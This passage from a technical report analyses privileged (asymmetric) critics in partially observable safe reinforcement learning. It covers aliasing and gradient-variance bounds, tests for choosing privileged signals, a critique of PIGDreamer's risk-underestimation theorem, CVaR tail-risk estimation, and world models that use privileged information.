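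The agent needs only the latest observation to act optimally in this problem. A memory that is good enough for the actor can therefore still lead a symmetric critic to estimate values incorrectly.

The formula is much less useful for predicting how large the improvement will be. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the critic bootstraps after every step, and the memory's probabilities are always off by 0.1. The aliasing term is then 2,000, although no value in the problem can exceed 100. At this discount, any constant gap above 0.005 makes the term exceed the largest possible error. Both results are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The state removes a source of error, but designers still have to measure how much that matters in their own task.

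### From the critic to the policy

A second bound covers the policies $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{T-1}$ that training passes through:

$$
(1-\gamma)\min_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} + \bar C_\infty\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + \frac{2\sqrt{6}}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}^{\pi_t}\Big).
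$$

The bound compares the learned policy with $\pi^*$, the best policy that uses the given memory, so giving the critic the state cannot make up for a memory that is too poor to act on. The terms $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ shrink with more policy updates and more samples per update. The sum contains the critic errors from the first two bounds. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ again adds up the gaps between $\hat b$ and $b$, but along the path of $\pi^*$, and it is also zero for the asymmetric critic. Using the state can increase both $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ and the approximation error inside the critic errors.

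The factor $\bar C_\infty$ measures how much more often the best policy visits some situation than the policies in training do. The analysis assumes this factor is finite, so every policy during training must keep some chance of reaching everything the best policy reaches. This assumption leaves out much of the difficulty of exploration. It also fits safe learning poorly, because a growing penalty drives the policy away from risky places, including some that the best policy may need to pass through.

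The theorem also assumes that states, actions, observations and memories are discrete, that the critics are linear, and that the memory doesn't learn. These assumptions exclude most systems in use, which usually train a recurrent memory alongside a deep critic. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that their result still helps to explain such systems, since a learned memory can alias throughout training and especially at the start. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The analysis also doesn't include a cost limit. The critic bound still applies to costs between 0 and 1, since it concerns a fixed policy and doesn't depend on whether the signal is a reward or a cost. The policy bound assumes a single unchanging reward, which a changing Lagrange multiplier violates.

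### The price in noisier updates

In this analysis, the actor's update comes from a regression. The algorithm looks for the direction $w$ that makes $\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m), w\rangle$ match the advantage as closely as possible, and $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ is the remaining error. With an asymmetric critic, the advantage depends on the state, but the inner product depends only on the memory and the action. Lambrechts and colleagues note that this error may therefore be larger than with a symmetric critic, even when the critic stores a separate value for every case.

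The two-door problem is an example. Take a policy that picks one of the two doors at random and never takes the detour. The policy and each door have an expected cost of 0.5, so the exact cost advantage given the history is 0 for both doors. When the hazard is on the left, the asymmetric critic gives the left door an advantage of +0.5 and the right door −0.5. The signs reverse when the hazard is on the right, so each door's advantage averages to 0. The regression's best solution is $w = 0$ with either critic, which leaves a mismatch of 0.5 with the asymmetric critic and none with the symmetric one.

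Suppose one parameter shifts probability from the right door to the left. Each episode then contributes 0.25 to the cost gradient if the hazard is on the left and −0.25 if it is on the right, whichever door the agent picks. Over 100 episodes, the average has a standard deviation of 0.025 around a true value of 0. The Lagrange multiplier amplifies this noise. A door earns 6 more than the detour at an expected cost of 0.5, so the multiplier settles at 12 when the limit holds exactly. An advantage of ±0.5 then enters the update as ±6, which is as large as the reward difference between a door and the detour.

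*On Centralized Critics* describes the same drawback in multi-agent learning, where critics that take the state as input can add both bias and variance to the actor's gradient.

But the comparison above makes the symmetric critic look better than it is, because it assumes exact action values. Many algorithms instead estimate the advantage from the measured cost. In the two-door problem that cost is 0 or 1, so subtracting the average of 0.5 gives an estimated advantage of ±0.5 for the symmetric critic too.

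With measured costs, giving the critic the true state can even reduce the noise. For example, a slippery floor might add 1 to the cost in half of all episodes, whatever the agent does, without the agent being able to detect it. A symmetric critic predicts 0.5 and leaves an error of ±0.5 in every update, while a critic that sees the floor predicts the cost exactly. The true state therefore removes noise from facts that change the cost of all actions equally. Facts that change which action is better still add noise if the actor can't observe them, and hidden hazards are usually of this kind.

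### When the plain method needs too many episodes

Averaging the critic's values over the belief before each update would remove the noise from the doors. The algorithm would compute 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0 directly, whereas the plain method averages over many episodes. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of update, although mainly because the plain method can require many episodes.

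They prove that the plain asymmetric actor-critic, even with the unbiased history-state critic, can need super-polynomially many episodes, meaning that the number grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds for tables that store a separate entry for every history, and it rests on standard hardness assumptions from complexity theory. It applies even to a comparatively friendly class of problems, in which different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. If $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts, the condition is

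$$
\big\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\big\|_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\,\|b - b'\|_1 \quad \text{for all beliefs } b, b',
$$

with some $\kappa > 0$. The two-door problem fails this condition, since the agent observes the same thing wherever the hazard is.

The proof derives the number of episodes needed from the computation needed. In each round, the plain method collects $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and does work roughly proportional to $KH$, so its total computation grows in proportion to its number of episodes. But finding a near-optimal policy for this class takes super-polynomial computation, even for a planner that knows the whole model. The plain method must therefore use super-polynomially many episodes to find one. Far fewer episodes may contain enough information, but the method doesn't extract it.

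Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by computing more between episodes. Their algorithm first explores with policies that see the true state, which is much easier than exploring from observations, and it estimates the transition and observation probabilities. It removes states that are almost impossible to reach and redirects their probability to other states, because poor estimates for them could break the condition on observations. From this model it computes an approximate belief $\hat b(z)$ for every possible window $z$ of the last $L$ observations and actions. Then it updates the policy for all windows at once, including those that no episode has contained:

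$$
\pi^{t}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi^{t-1}(a \mid z)\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat b(z)}\big[Q^{t-1}(z, s, a)\big]\Big),
$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The number of episodes is now polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, $1/\kappa$ and the inverse of the permitted error. For comparison, earlier algorithms for this class without privileged information had quasi-polynomial guarantees, which grow roughly like $x^{\log x}$.

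The computation is still quasi-polynomial, and it can be enormous. The window length must grow like $\kappa^{-4}\log(SH/\epsilon)$, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. With $\kappa = 0.5$, ten states, 1,000 steps and an error of 0.1, the window is about 184 steps long if the hidden constants are 1. Two actions and two observations would then give more than $10^{110}$ possible windows.

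The result is compatible with the analysis of Lambrechts and colleagues, which compares the bounds for two critics and finds no aliasing error for the one that receives the state. Neither bound guarantees fast learning. On the hard problems of Cai and colleagues, either some quantity in the bound, such as the coverage factor $\bar C_\infty$ or the number of features, must be very large, or the memory must be too short for a good policy. Giving the critic the state can therefore remove the aliasing error while learning still requires an impractical number of episodes.

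Cai and colleagues ran tiny experiments, with two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps. In eight configurations where the history reveals the state, the belief-weighted method earned more reward than the plain one in seven, for example 7.10 against 6.41, though the spreads often overlapped. Copying a privileged teacher did best in all eight, which fits the earlier analysis that imitation fails when the student can't work out what the teacher sees. The researchers' methods also came out ahead on random problems where the history doesn't reveal the state, but the researchers leave scaling to deep networks as future work.

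### Less than the full state

Simulators don't always expose the full state, which may also contain hundreds of numbers unrelated to reward or cost. Ebi and colleagues therefore let the critic take the history and any privileged signal $i_t$ that depends on the current state. As with the full state, the gradient stays unbiased because the actor's action is independent of the signal given the history. The signal can even be a teacher's action, which lets the critic benefit from the teacher's knowledge without making the actor imitate the teacher.

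The argument fails for signals that depend on the action under evaluation. If the signal were "a collision follows within a second", the critic would predict the collision, the measured cost would match that prediction, and the action that caused the collision would not be penalized. Engineers can easily make this mistake when they log data for use in hindsight.

The memory-state critic can rely on the actor's compressed memory only because it sees the full state, so a partial signal also loses this advantage. Suppose the signal contains a forklift's position but not its speed. The history may reveal the speed even though the actor's memory has dropped it. A critic with only the signal and that memory would bootstrap from an average over different speeds, and the aliasing error would return. The theorem of Ebi and colleagues assumes the full history, and the critic in their navigation experiments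 has its own recurrent network.

They compared partial signals with the full state on twelve tasks, with 20 runs for each configuration. In Car-Flag, where a car must find out which end of a track holds the good flag, giving the critic only the car's velocity beat every alternative. The full state was slightly better in the Heaven-Hell task. The clearest numbers come from a pole-balancing task in which the actor sees positions but no velocities:

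| Privileged signal | Mean final return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Cart velocity | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Both velocities | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Full state | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Giving the critic one well-chosen number worked as well as giving it the full state, but a badly chosen number helped little. In a card-matching task, the critic with the full state seemed to have trouble converging, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the state's many irrelevant features. In Repeat First, where the agent must keep naming the first card it saw, the symmetric critic had the best learning curve on average, although the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. For six of the twelve tasks, the learning curves show only the best of several partial signals, which biases the comparison with the full state in favour of partial signals.

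Partial signals can also shorten training. In the larger of two maze tasks with image-like grids, training took 66% longer with the full state than with a symmetric critic, but only 12% longer with a partial signal. On the four simpler navigation tasks, training took about the same time with either signal.

### Two tests for a signal

Ebi and colleagues propose one test for use before training. It asks whether a signal says anything about the future return $G_t$ that the history and the action don't already contain:

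1. Collect episodes with any exploratory policy, even a random one.
2. Train one model to predict the return from the history and the action, and another to predict the signal from the same inputs.
3. Subtract the predictions. The residuals are the parts of the return and the signal that the history and action leave unexplained.
4. Measure how strongly the two sets of residuals depend on each other.
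5. Shuffle the return residuals between episodes many times and count how often chance alone produces an equally strong dependence.

If chance rarely does so, the signal passes. The result depends on good prediction models, since their errors end up in the residuals.

The second test follows the first and uses two trained critics. One predicts the return from the history and action, and the other also receives the signal. The test computes how much the signal reduces the mean squared error on each held-out episode, then checks whether the average reduction across episodes is reliably above zero. The episodes can come from any fixed policy, so this test doesn't require a good actor either.

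To check both tests, the researchers built random environments with 20 states and five features per state. In the main example, the agent observes features 1 and 2, while the reward depends almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The first test used 250 episodes of 25 steps under a random policy. The last column shows the summed returns from evaluations during training, averaged over ten runs. A symmetric critic reached 106,000.

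| Features in the signal | Mean p-value before training | Mean p-value afterwards | Summed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.438 | 0.801 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.170 | 0.397 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 110,000 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.038 | 0.072 | 119,000 |

The signal with both relevant features has the lowest p-values and the best return, 16% above the symmetric critic. Its lead over the full state is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation about 18,000). Feature 5 passes neither test on its own but is part of the best signal, so designers should test combinations as well as single features. Features 3 and 4 together clearly pass the second test but add almost no return, which shows that a signal can improve predictions without improving the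 policy.

The first test can also miss signals that matter for safety, as the two-door problem shows. Under a random policy, a hazard on the left makes the left door cost 0.5 more than expected and the right door 0.5 less. Pooled over both doors, the cost residual is +0.5 as often as −0.5 wherever the hazard is. The residuals are therefore independent of the hazard's location, and the test would reject the one fact that determines the cost. Running the test separately for each action fixes this. The second test succeeds if its critics take the action as input, because knowing the hazard's location then reduces the squared error for each door from 0.25 to 0. Critics that predict a value without the action would show no gain.

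### Choosing signals for a safety task

Ebi and colleagues tested signals for predicting reward, so applying their results to cost is an inference. The mathematics is the same for both, but safety costs are often rare, and they depend on combinations of hazard and action like those in the two-door problem.

The designer can begin with the simulator's cost function and list everything that determines its output, such as distances to hazards, contact forces and floor friction. The list should also include whatever determines how these quantities change, such as the speed of a moving hazard or the route another vehicle will take. A signal that covers a complete list acts like a full state for predicting cost, so the critic may need only that signal and the actor's memory. If the list is incomplete, the critic needs its own record of the history.

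Next, the designer trains a model to predict each item from the agent's history and removes the items that the model predicts almost perfectly. But when the agent observes camera images, the robot experiments of Pinto and colleagues suggest that a compact version of something visible can be worth keeping even though it contains no new information.

The designer applies the two tests to the remaining items, with future cost in place of future reward. The number of harmful episodes matters more than the total number. If 1% of episodes contain a collision, 250 episodes contain only two or three collision cases, which is far too few. A random policy may collide more often and supply enough cases, but it meets different hazards from those a cautious policy meets later, so the designer should repeat the tests during training. For the second test, reporting the error separately for episodes with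 and without harm helps because the many harmless episodes can otherwise hide a large improvement in the few harmful ones.

The last check compares short training runs in which the critic receives either the chosen signal, the full state or no privileged signal, with the same random seeds and cost limit. The symmetric runs, which have no privileged signal, are included because extra information can be useless, as it was in PointButton1, a simulated safety task discussed later.

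## Estimating risk with a cost critic that sees the true state

So far, this report has treated the cost critic as a reward critic trained on a different signal. PIGDreamer (Huang et al.) makes a stronger claim that is specific to safety. It argues that agents without privileged information underestimate their future risk, and that a critic with access to the true state estimates it more accurately. The argument uses a formal model and one theorem. The theorem is true, but it compares two quantities that cost critics don't estimate, with or without access to the true state.

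### The asymmetric constrained model

The model is the asymmetric constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or ACPOMDP. It keeps the rewards, costs and limits of the constrained POMDP, and the actor still chooses its actions from the belief $b$. Only the calculation of long-term values changes. The critic receives the true state and learns

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big], \qquad V^*_{\text{asym}}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^*(s).$$

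The cost values follow the same equations with $C$ in place of $R$, including the maximum over actions. In the ordinary constrained POMDP, by contrast, the agent has to choose one action for the whole belief:

$$V^*_{\text{sym}}(b) = \max_a \Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*_{\text{sym}}(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the average reward over the belief and $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Theorem 3.3 of the PIGDreamer paper states that, for every belief,

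$$V^*_{\text{asym}}(b) \ge V^*_{\text{sym}}(b).$$

For rewards, Huang and colleagues conclude that the asymmetric model yields better policies. For costs, the inequality means that values without the state are never higher than values with it, and they conclude that agents without privileged information tend to underestimate future safety risks.

They also argue that seeing the state makes the critic's task smaller, so it needs fewer updates. A table of $V^*(s)$ has one entry per state, whereas an exact value function over beliefs is a set of vectors whose size can grow as $|\Gamma_t| = |A|\,|\Gamma_{t-1}|^{|O|}$, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. With two of each, the first four steps give 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 vectors without pruning useless ones.

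### The proof

The idea behind the theorem is simple. An agent that sees the state can always ignore it and behave like one that doesn't, so its best result can't be worse. The formal proof reaches the same conclusion in two steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V^*_{\text{asym}}(b) &= \sum_s b(s) \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big] \\
&\ge \max_a \sum_s b(s) \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big] \\
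&\ge \max_a \Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o \max_{\alpha} \sum_{s,s'} b(s)\, T(s' \mid s,a)\, O(o \mid s')\, \alpha(s')\Big] = V^*_{\text{sym}}(b).
\end{aligned}
$$

The agent picks the best action for each state separately in the first line, but must pick one action for all the states in the second, so the second total can't be higher.

The third line does the same to the agent's future decisions. Each $\alpha$ represents a plan that specifies the action to take after every possible sequence of observations, and $\alpha(s')$ is the return from following it from state $s'$. An agent that has only the observation $o$ must choose one plan for all the states that could have produced $o$.

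The published proof makes a small error by treating $V^*(s')$ as equal to the largest $\alpha(s')$. In general $V^*(s')$ is larger, because even a plan chosen with knowledge of $s'$ is carried out without access to the later states. The theorem still holds because the proof only requires $V^*(s')$ to be at least as large.

The theorem compares two optimal agents, only one of which sees the true state. The argument doesn't involve a learned critic, a training algorithm or the agent's current policy.

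### An upper bound that may be out of reach

Planning researchers have long used the same formula. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) lists it as the MDP approximation, which solves the problem as if the agent could see the true state and averages the resulting values over the belief. This gives an upper bound on what the real agent can achieve. Bounds that assume the agent learns the state later are tighter, and a theorem in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that the MDP approximation is the loosest of the bounds it compares.

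Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, give an example that shows how loose such bounds can be. The environment is in one of two states with equal probability. The agent may guess the state, which ends the episode and earns 1 if the guess is right, or it may wait. Waiting changes the state with probability 0.2 and reveals nothing. With a discount of 0.9, the bounds are:

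| When the calculation reveals the state | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Immediately (the ACPOMDP formula) | 1 |
| From the next step on | 0.9 |
| One step late | 0.72 |
| Two steps late | 0.55 |
| Never (the actual problem) | 0.5 |

In the middle three rows, the best first action is to wait, because the calculation assumes that the agent is about to learn something. A real agent that trusted these values would wait, find its belief unchanged, and wait again. It would never guess and would receive no reward. But *Online Planning Algorithms* points out that actions that do gather information always look suboptimal under the looser bounds, because the agent has no reason to seek information it is assumed to receive anyway. This is a problem for safety tasks, where looking before driving often keeps the cost down.

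In the two-door problem, the ACPOMDP formula gives a reward of 10, although the best deployable policy earns only 5.2 within the limit. Cai and colleagues more carefully define the goal as finding the best policy that acts on the history, even though training may use policies that see the state. So the theorem doesn't show that a privileged critic produces a better deployable policy. In their own ablation, discussed later, Huang and colleagues found only a marginal gain when they kept the privileged critics but left out another use of the privileged information.

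Krale and colleagues mention certification as a proper use of the bound, since an upper bound shows how much a better policy could still gain. Planners also use it to discard an action whose upper bound lies below another action's guaranteed value. For safety, the useful version takes the smallest cost in each state instead of the largest. If even an agent that sees the true state can't bring its expected cost below 0.2, then no policy can meet a limit of 0.1, and the designer should change the task or the limit before training. If that agent can meet the limit, the agent being trained may still be unable to, because it may need information it won't have.

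### Optimal cost and the cost of the current policy

The conclusion about underestimated risk depends on the maximum in the cost equation. A maximum over rewards describes an agent that does its best, so a maximum over costs describes one that does as much damage as it can. In the two-door problem, such an agent has a cost of 1 if it can see the hazard and 0.5 if it can't. In this sense, costs are lower without privileged information. Taken literally, the model's cost constraint can't be met here, because the value of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.1 whatever the actor does.

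The inequality reverses when the agents take the lowest-cost action in each state. Both agents can reach a cost of 0 if the detour exists. If it is removed, the informed agent still reaches 0 by taking the safe door, but the uninformed agent can do no better than 0.5.

| Cost in the two-door problem | With the state | Without the state |
|---|---|---|
| Costliest action | 1 | 0.5 |
| Least costly action, detour removed | 0 | 0.5 |
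| Best policy within the limit | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fixed policy "always left" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the relevant one for an actor-critic method, because its critics evaluate the policy being trained. Under "always left", the cost is 1 if the hazard is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. A critic that sees the state predicts these two values, which average to 0.5 over the belief. A critic that sees only the history predicts 0.5 directly. This is the averaging rule from *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, applied to cost, and it holds for every policy and every history. If both critics are exact, the history-only critic does not systematically underestimate cost, so access to the state has no such bias to correct.

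PIGDreamer uses such policy-based values. Its cost critic receives the latent states of both world models and learns the expected cost of the actor's own behaviour, without any maximum over actions. The algorithm is therefore sounder than the theory offered for it, but the theorem's inequality doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't get the smaller table, because one entry per state is enough only for an agent whose actions depend on the state. A memory-state critic needs an entry for every combination of state and memory, which is more than a symmetric critic needs.

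A learned critic's errors can hide risk. In the dark-room example, a symmetric cost critic gave the dangerous door and the safe one the same risk. Training can turn such errors into a bias, because the actor moves toward actions with low estimated costs. Suppose three actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The lowest estimate is 0.4 in seven cases out of eight, so on average the preferred action's estimated cost is 0.075 below its true cost.

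Smaller errors would shrink this bias. If seeing the true state makes the critic more accurate, the actor will underestimate its risk less, and Huang and colleagues' conclusion may hold in practice. That depends on how well the two critics learn in a given task, which the theorem doesn't address.

### What the state adds to a cost estimate

The two critics agree on the average but differ on single cases. Let $Z$ be the total future cost under the current policy and $V_C^\pi$ its expected value. For a given history, its variance has two parts:

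$$\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid h) = \underbrace{\sum_s b(s)\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid h,s)}_{\text{within states}} + \underbrace{\sum_s b(s)\big(V_C^\pi(h,s) - V_C^\pi(h)\big)^2}_{\text{between states}}.$$

The within-state part is the randomness that remains once the state is known, and the between-state part comes from not knowing the state. A history critic can reduce its mean squared error only to the total variance, while a history-state critic can reduce it to the within-state part.

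Under "always left", all of the variance of 0.25 is between the states, so a critic that sees the hazard predicts every outcome perfectly. A second made-up example is closer to the rare accidents that safety work usually addresses. A robot drives past the end of a shelf. On 10% of its visits, a forklift is hidden behind the shelf, and driving on then causes a collision 5% of the time. A collision has a cost of 1, and there are no collisions without a forklift, so the expected cost is 0.005.

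| Variance of the cost | "Always left" | Hidden forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Within states | 0 | 0.00475 |
| Between states | 0.25 | 0.000225 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.004975 |

For the forklift, knowing the state removes only 4.5% of the squared prediction error. The signal is still useful because the critic's predictions can also replace measured collisions in the actor's updates. Each encounter with the forklift then counts as a cost of 0.05, whether or not the robot hit it, so the actor also learns from near misses. A designer who judged the signal by the reduction in prediction error, as in the second test of Ebi and colleagues, might wrongly discard it.

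Estimating the risk of this history with a standard error of 10% takes about 19,900 visits when counting collisions, but about 900 when averaging the predictions of an accurate privileged critic. In the door problem, using the critic's predictions does not reduce the number of visits needed, because they vary as much between the two states as the measured costs do.

The critic still needs about 1,900 encounters with a forklift to learn the 5% from real collisions to the same precision. Collecting them all at this one shelf would take 19,000 visits and remove nearly the whole advantage. But the 5% also holds at other shelves when the robot, its memory and the forklift are in the same state, so the critic can learn from encounters all over the warehouse. Estimating how often a forklift stands behind a particular shelf requires no collisions. A symmetric critic can't separate this frequency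 from the risk of collision once a forklift is there. It treats a busy aisle and a quiet aisle as different histories with different risks, and it must learn each risk from collisions in that aisle or rely on its network to generalise.

This is a better argument for a privileged cost critic than the theorem is, but it has limits. If the critic has learned a risk of 2% instead of 5%, the updates give every near miss the wrong weight. The deployed robot also still can't see behind the shelf, so it can only learn to slow down at all shelves that look like this one, by an amount that fits their average risk.

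### Tail risk

An expected cost of 0.5 can mean minor damage in every second episode or a disaster in one episode out of twenty, and a limit on expected cost does not distinguish between the two. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists vulnerability to rare extreme events as a weakness of methods that constrain expected cost.

A common alternative is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ it equals the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for rewards. With the sign reversed for costs, the definition is

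$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $z$ is the cost at which the worst share begins.

Suppose the history leaves a 5% chance of a dangerous state that costs 10 and a 95% chance of a harmless state that costs 0. Half of the worst 10% of outcomes then cost 10 and half cost 0, so their mean is 5. A privileged critic that computes this tail mean separately in each state gets 10 for the dangerous state and 0 for the harmless one. Averaging these values over the belief would be correct for expected costs, but here it gives 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is the expected cost and only a tenth of the true tail mean.

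This follows from the definition. The calculation for the whole history uses one threshold $z$ for all states, while the separate calculations use the threshold that makes each state's own figure smallest. Averaging the separate figures therefore can't overstate the tail, and it understates the tail whenever the states need different thresholds. The proof of Theorem 3.3 used the same reasoning, since separate choices for each state also beat a single common choice there. Here, though, the critic *with* privileged information is the one in error, which is the reverse of what Huang and colleagues concluded.

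An exact formula for combining the states does exist. Hau and colleagues give a short proof of an earlier result, which for costs becomes

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s \operatorname{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_s / b(s)}(Z \mid s), \qquad \sum_s \zeta_s = 1, \quad 0 \le \alpha\,\zeta_s \le b(s).$$

The weights $\zeta_s$ replace the belief, and each state gets its own risk level. In the example, the dangerous state receives the largest weight allowed, 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Its risk level is 0.1 × 0.5/0.05 = 1, so the formula uses the mean cost in that state, which is 10. The harmless state gets the other half of the weight and contributes 0, so the total is 5, the correct value.

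This formula is correct for a fixed policy, but it can fail when a learning algorithm uses it to choose the best action for each state and risk level. Several published algorithms use it this way, and Hau and colleagues prove that the approach can miss the best policy no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. The problem is that the actions may then depend on the weights $\zeta$, which exist only in the calculation, while the real agent must commit to one behaviour. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value such an algorithm computes for its policy and the policy's true CVaR.

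The simplest remedy is to pool the cost distributions first and measure the tail afterwards. This requires a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost instead of its mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a typical design, in which the cost critic learns quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. For the quantile at level $\tau$, training penalises underestimates with weight $\tau$ and overestimates with weight $1-\tau$, so at $\tau = 0.9$ an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equal overestimate. The quantiles above the chosen level then give the CVaR.

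Averaging the quantiles of a privileged version of this critic across states removes the tail again. In the example, every quantile is 10 in the dangerous state and 0 in the harmless one, so every averaged quantile is 0.5. Preserving the tail requires mixing the outcomes themselves. A possible design, similar to the second critic suggested in *Credit Assignment Techniques*, draws sample costs from the privileged critic at each visited state and uses them to train another distributional critic that receives only the actor's memory. For each memory, the samples then include dangerous and harmless states in the proportions in which they occur with it, so the second critic learns the pooled distribution.

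CVaR can also be estimated using ordinary expectations. If the threshold $z$ is fixed and shared by all states, the CVaR formula contains only the mean of $\max(Z - z, 0)$, which can correctly be averaged over states. In the example, the best threshold is 0, the mean excess is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5. A privileged critic can predict this excess without biasing the actor's gradient. If $Z$ is the cost of a whole episode, the critic must also receive the cost accumulated so far, because this determines how close the episode is to the threshold. Hau and colleagues confirm that their objection doesn't affect methods that add the accumulated reward to the state, and the same holds for accumulated cost. The algorithm adjusts $z$ from time to time, as it does the Lagrange multiplier.

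Neither remedy produces more data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, nine tenths of the episodes contribute little to the estimate, and a cautious policy learns to avoid the episodes that matter. The quantile estimates can also be fragile. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains its reward critics with a noisy optimiser, but using that optimiser on the cost critic made the quantiles unstable, and the policy broke its constraints.

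### Distributional critics with privileged inputs

Agents for the racing game Gran Turismo already use critics that are both distributional and privileged. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) and *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) both describe agents whose actor drives from camera images and measurements of the car's own motion, while the critic also receives global information, such as the course's shape in the earlier agent. The later agent's critic represents its value distribution with 32 quantiles. These critics show that the combination can be trained at scale, but they predict racing rewards, so they provide no evidence about safety costs.

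Work on four-legged robots has gone further with risk. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the critic learns a distribution of returns, and the actor's advantages come from a chosen part of it, such as the unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. The policy receives the degree of caution as an input, so an operator can change it while the robot is walking. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) optimises CVaR directly and also uses the learned distribution to estimate the current level of risk. Both handle risk through the reward, without a separate cost critic.

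In the closest theoretical work, *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024), the agent may look at the hidden states after each episode, and it plans with models estimated from the data. The objective is the entropic risk measure, which for costs is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta Z}]$, where a larger $\beta > 0$ means more caution. As with CVaR, averaging the per-state risks can underestimate the overall risk. With $\beta = 1$, the 5% chance of a cost of 10 has an entropic risk of about 7.0, but the average of the per-state figures is again 0.5. This is easier to fix than with CVaR, because one can average $e^{\beta Z}$ over the states and then take the logarithm. Cai and colleagues point out that most algorithms with guarantees in the hindsight setting rely on a computationally intractable planning step.

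No published method yet seems to combine a distributional cost critic, privileged inputs and a learned Dreamer-style world model. PIGDreamer has the last two, but its cost critic predicts only a mean. Making that critic predict quantiles would be a modest change. It would be harder to make the world model generate hidden dangers as often as they really occur. If it produced the dangerous state in 2% of imagined episodes instead of 5%, the estimated mean cost of the worst 10% would be 2 instead of 5, even with a perfect critic.

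## Building a world model that uses privileged information

A critic trained on imagined rollouts can use privileged information only if a world model generates it. Some of the designs below add a second model to do this. Others keep a symmetric critic and use the privileged information to improve the world model's latent state.

In every design, the deployed agent consists of the encoder for its observations, the sequence model that updates its memory, and the actor. Engineers discard the other parts after training.

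### Predicting the privileged information from the history

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, made the smallest change. In ordinary Dreamer, the latent state has to predict the agent's own observation. In their version, Informed Dreamer, it has to predict the privileged information $i_t$ instead. The encoder still receives only the observation, so the agent can keep using it after deployment. With memory $m_t$ and code $e_t$, training maximises

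$$\mathbb{E}_{e_t \sim q(e_t \mid m_t, o_t)}\big[\log p(r_t \mid m_t, e_t) + \log p(i_t \mid m_t, e_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e_t \mid m_t, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(e_t \mid m_t)\big).$$

The first two terms encourage accurate predictions of the reward and the privileged information. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. As in Dreamer, this term keeps the encoder's codes close to the dynamics predictor's. A safe version adds a term for predicting the cost.

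Imagination in Informed Dreamer works exactly as in Dreamer. The critic is symmetric because it receives the same latent state as the actor. The privileged information only influences what the latent state retains.

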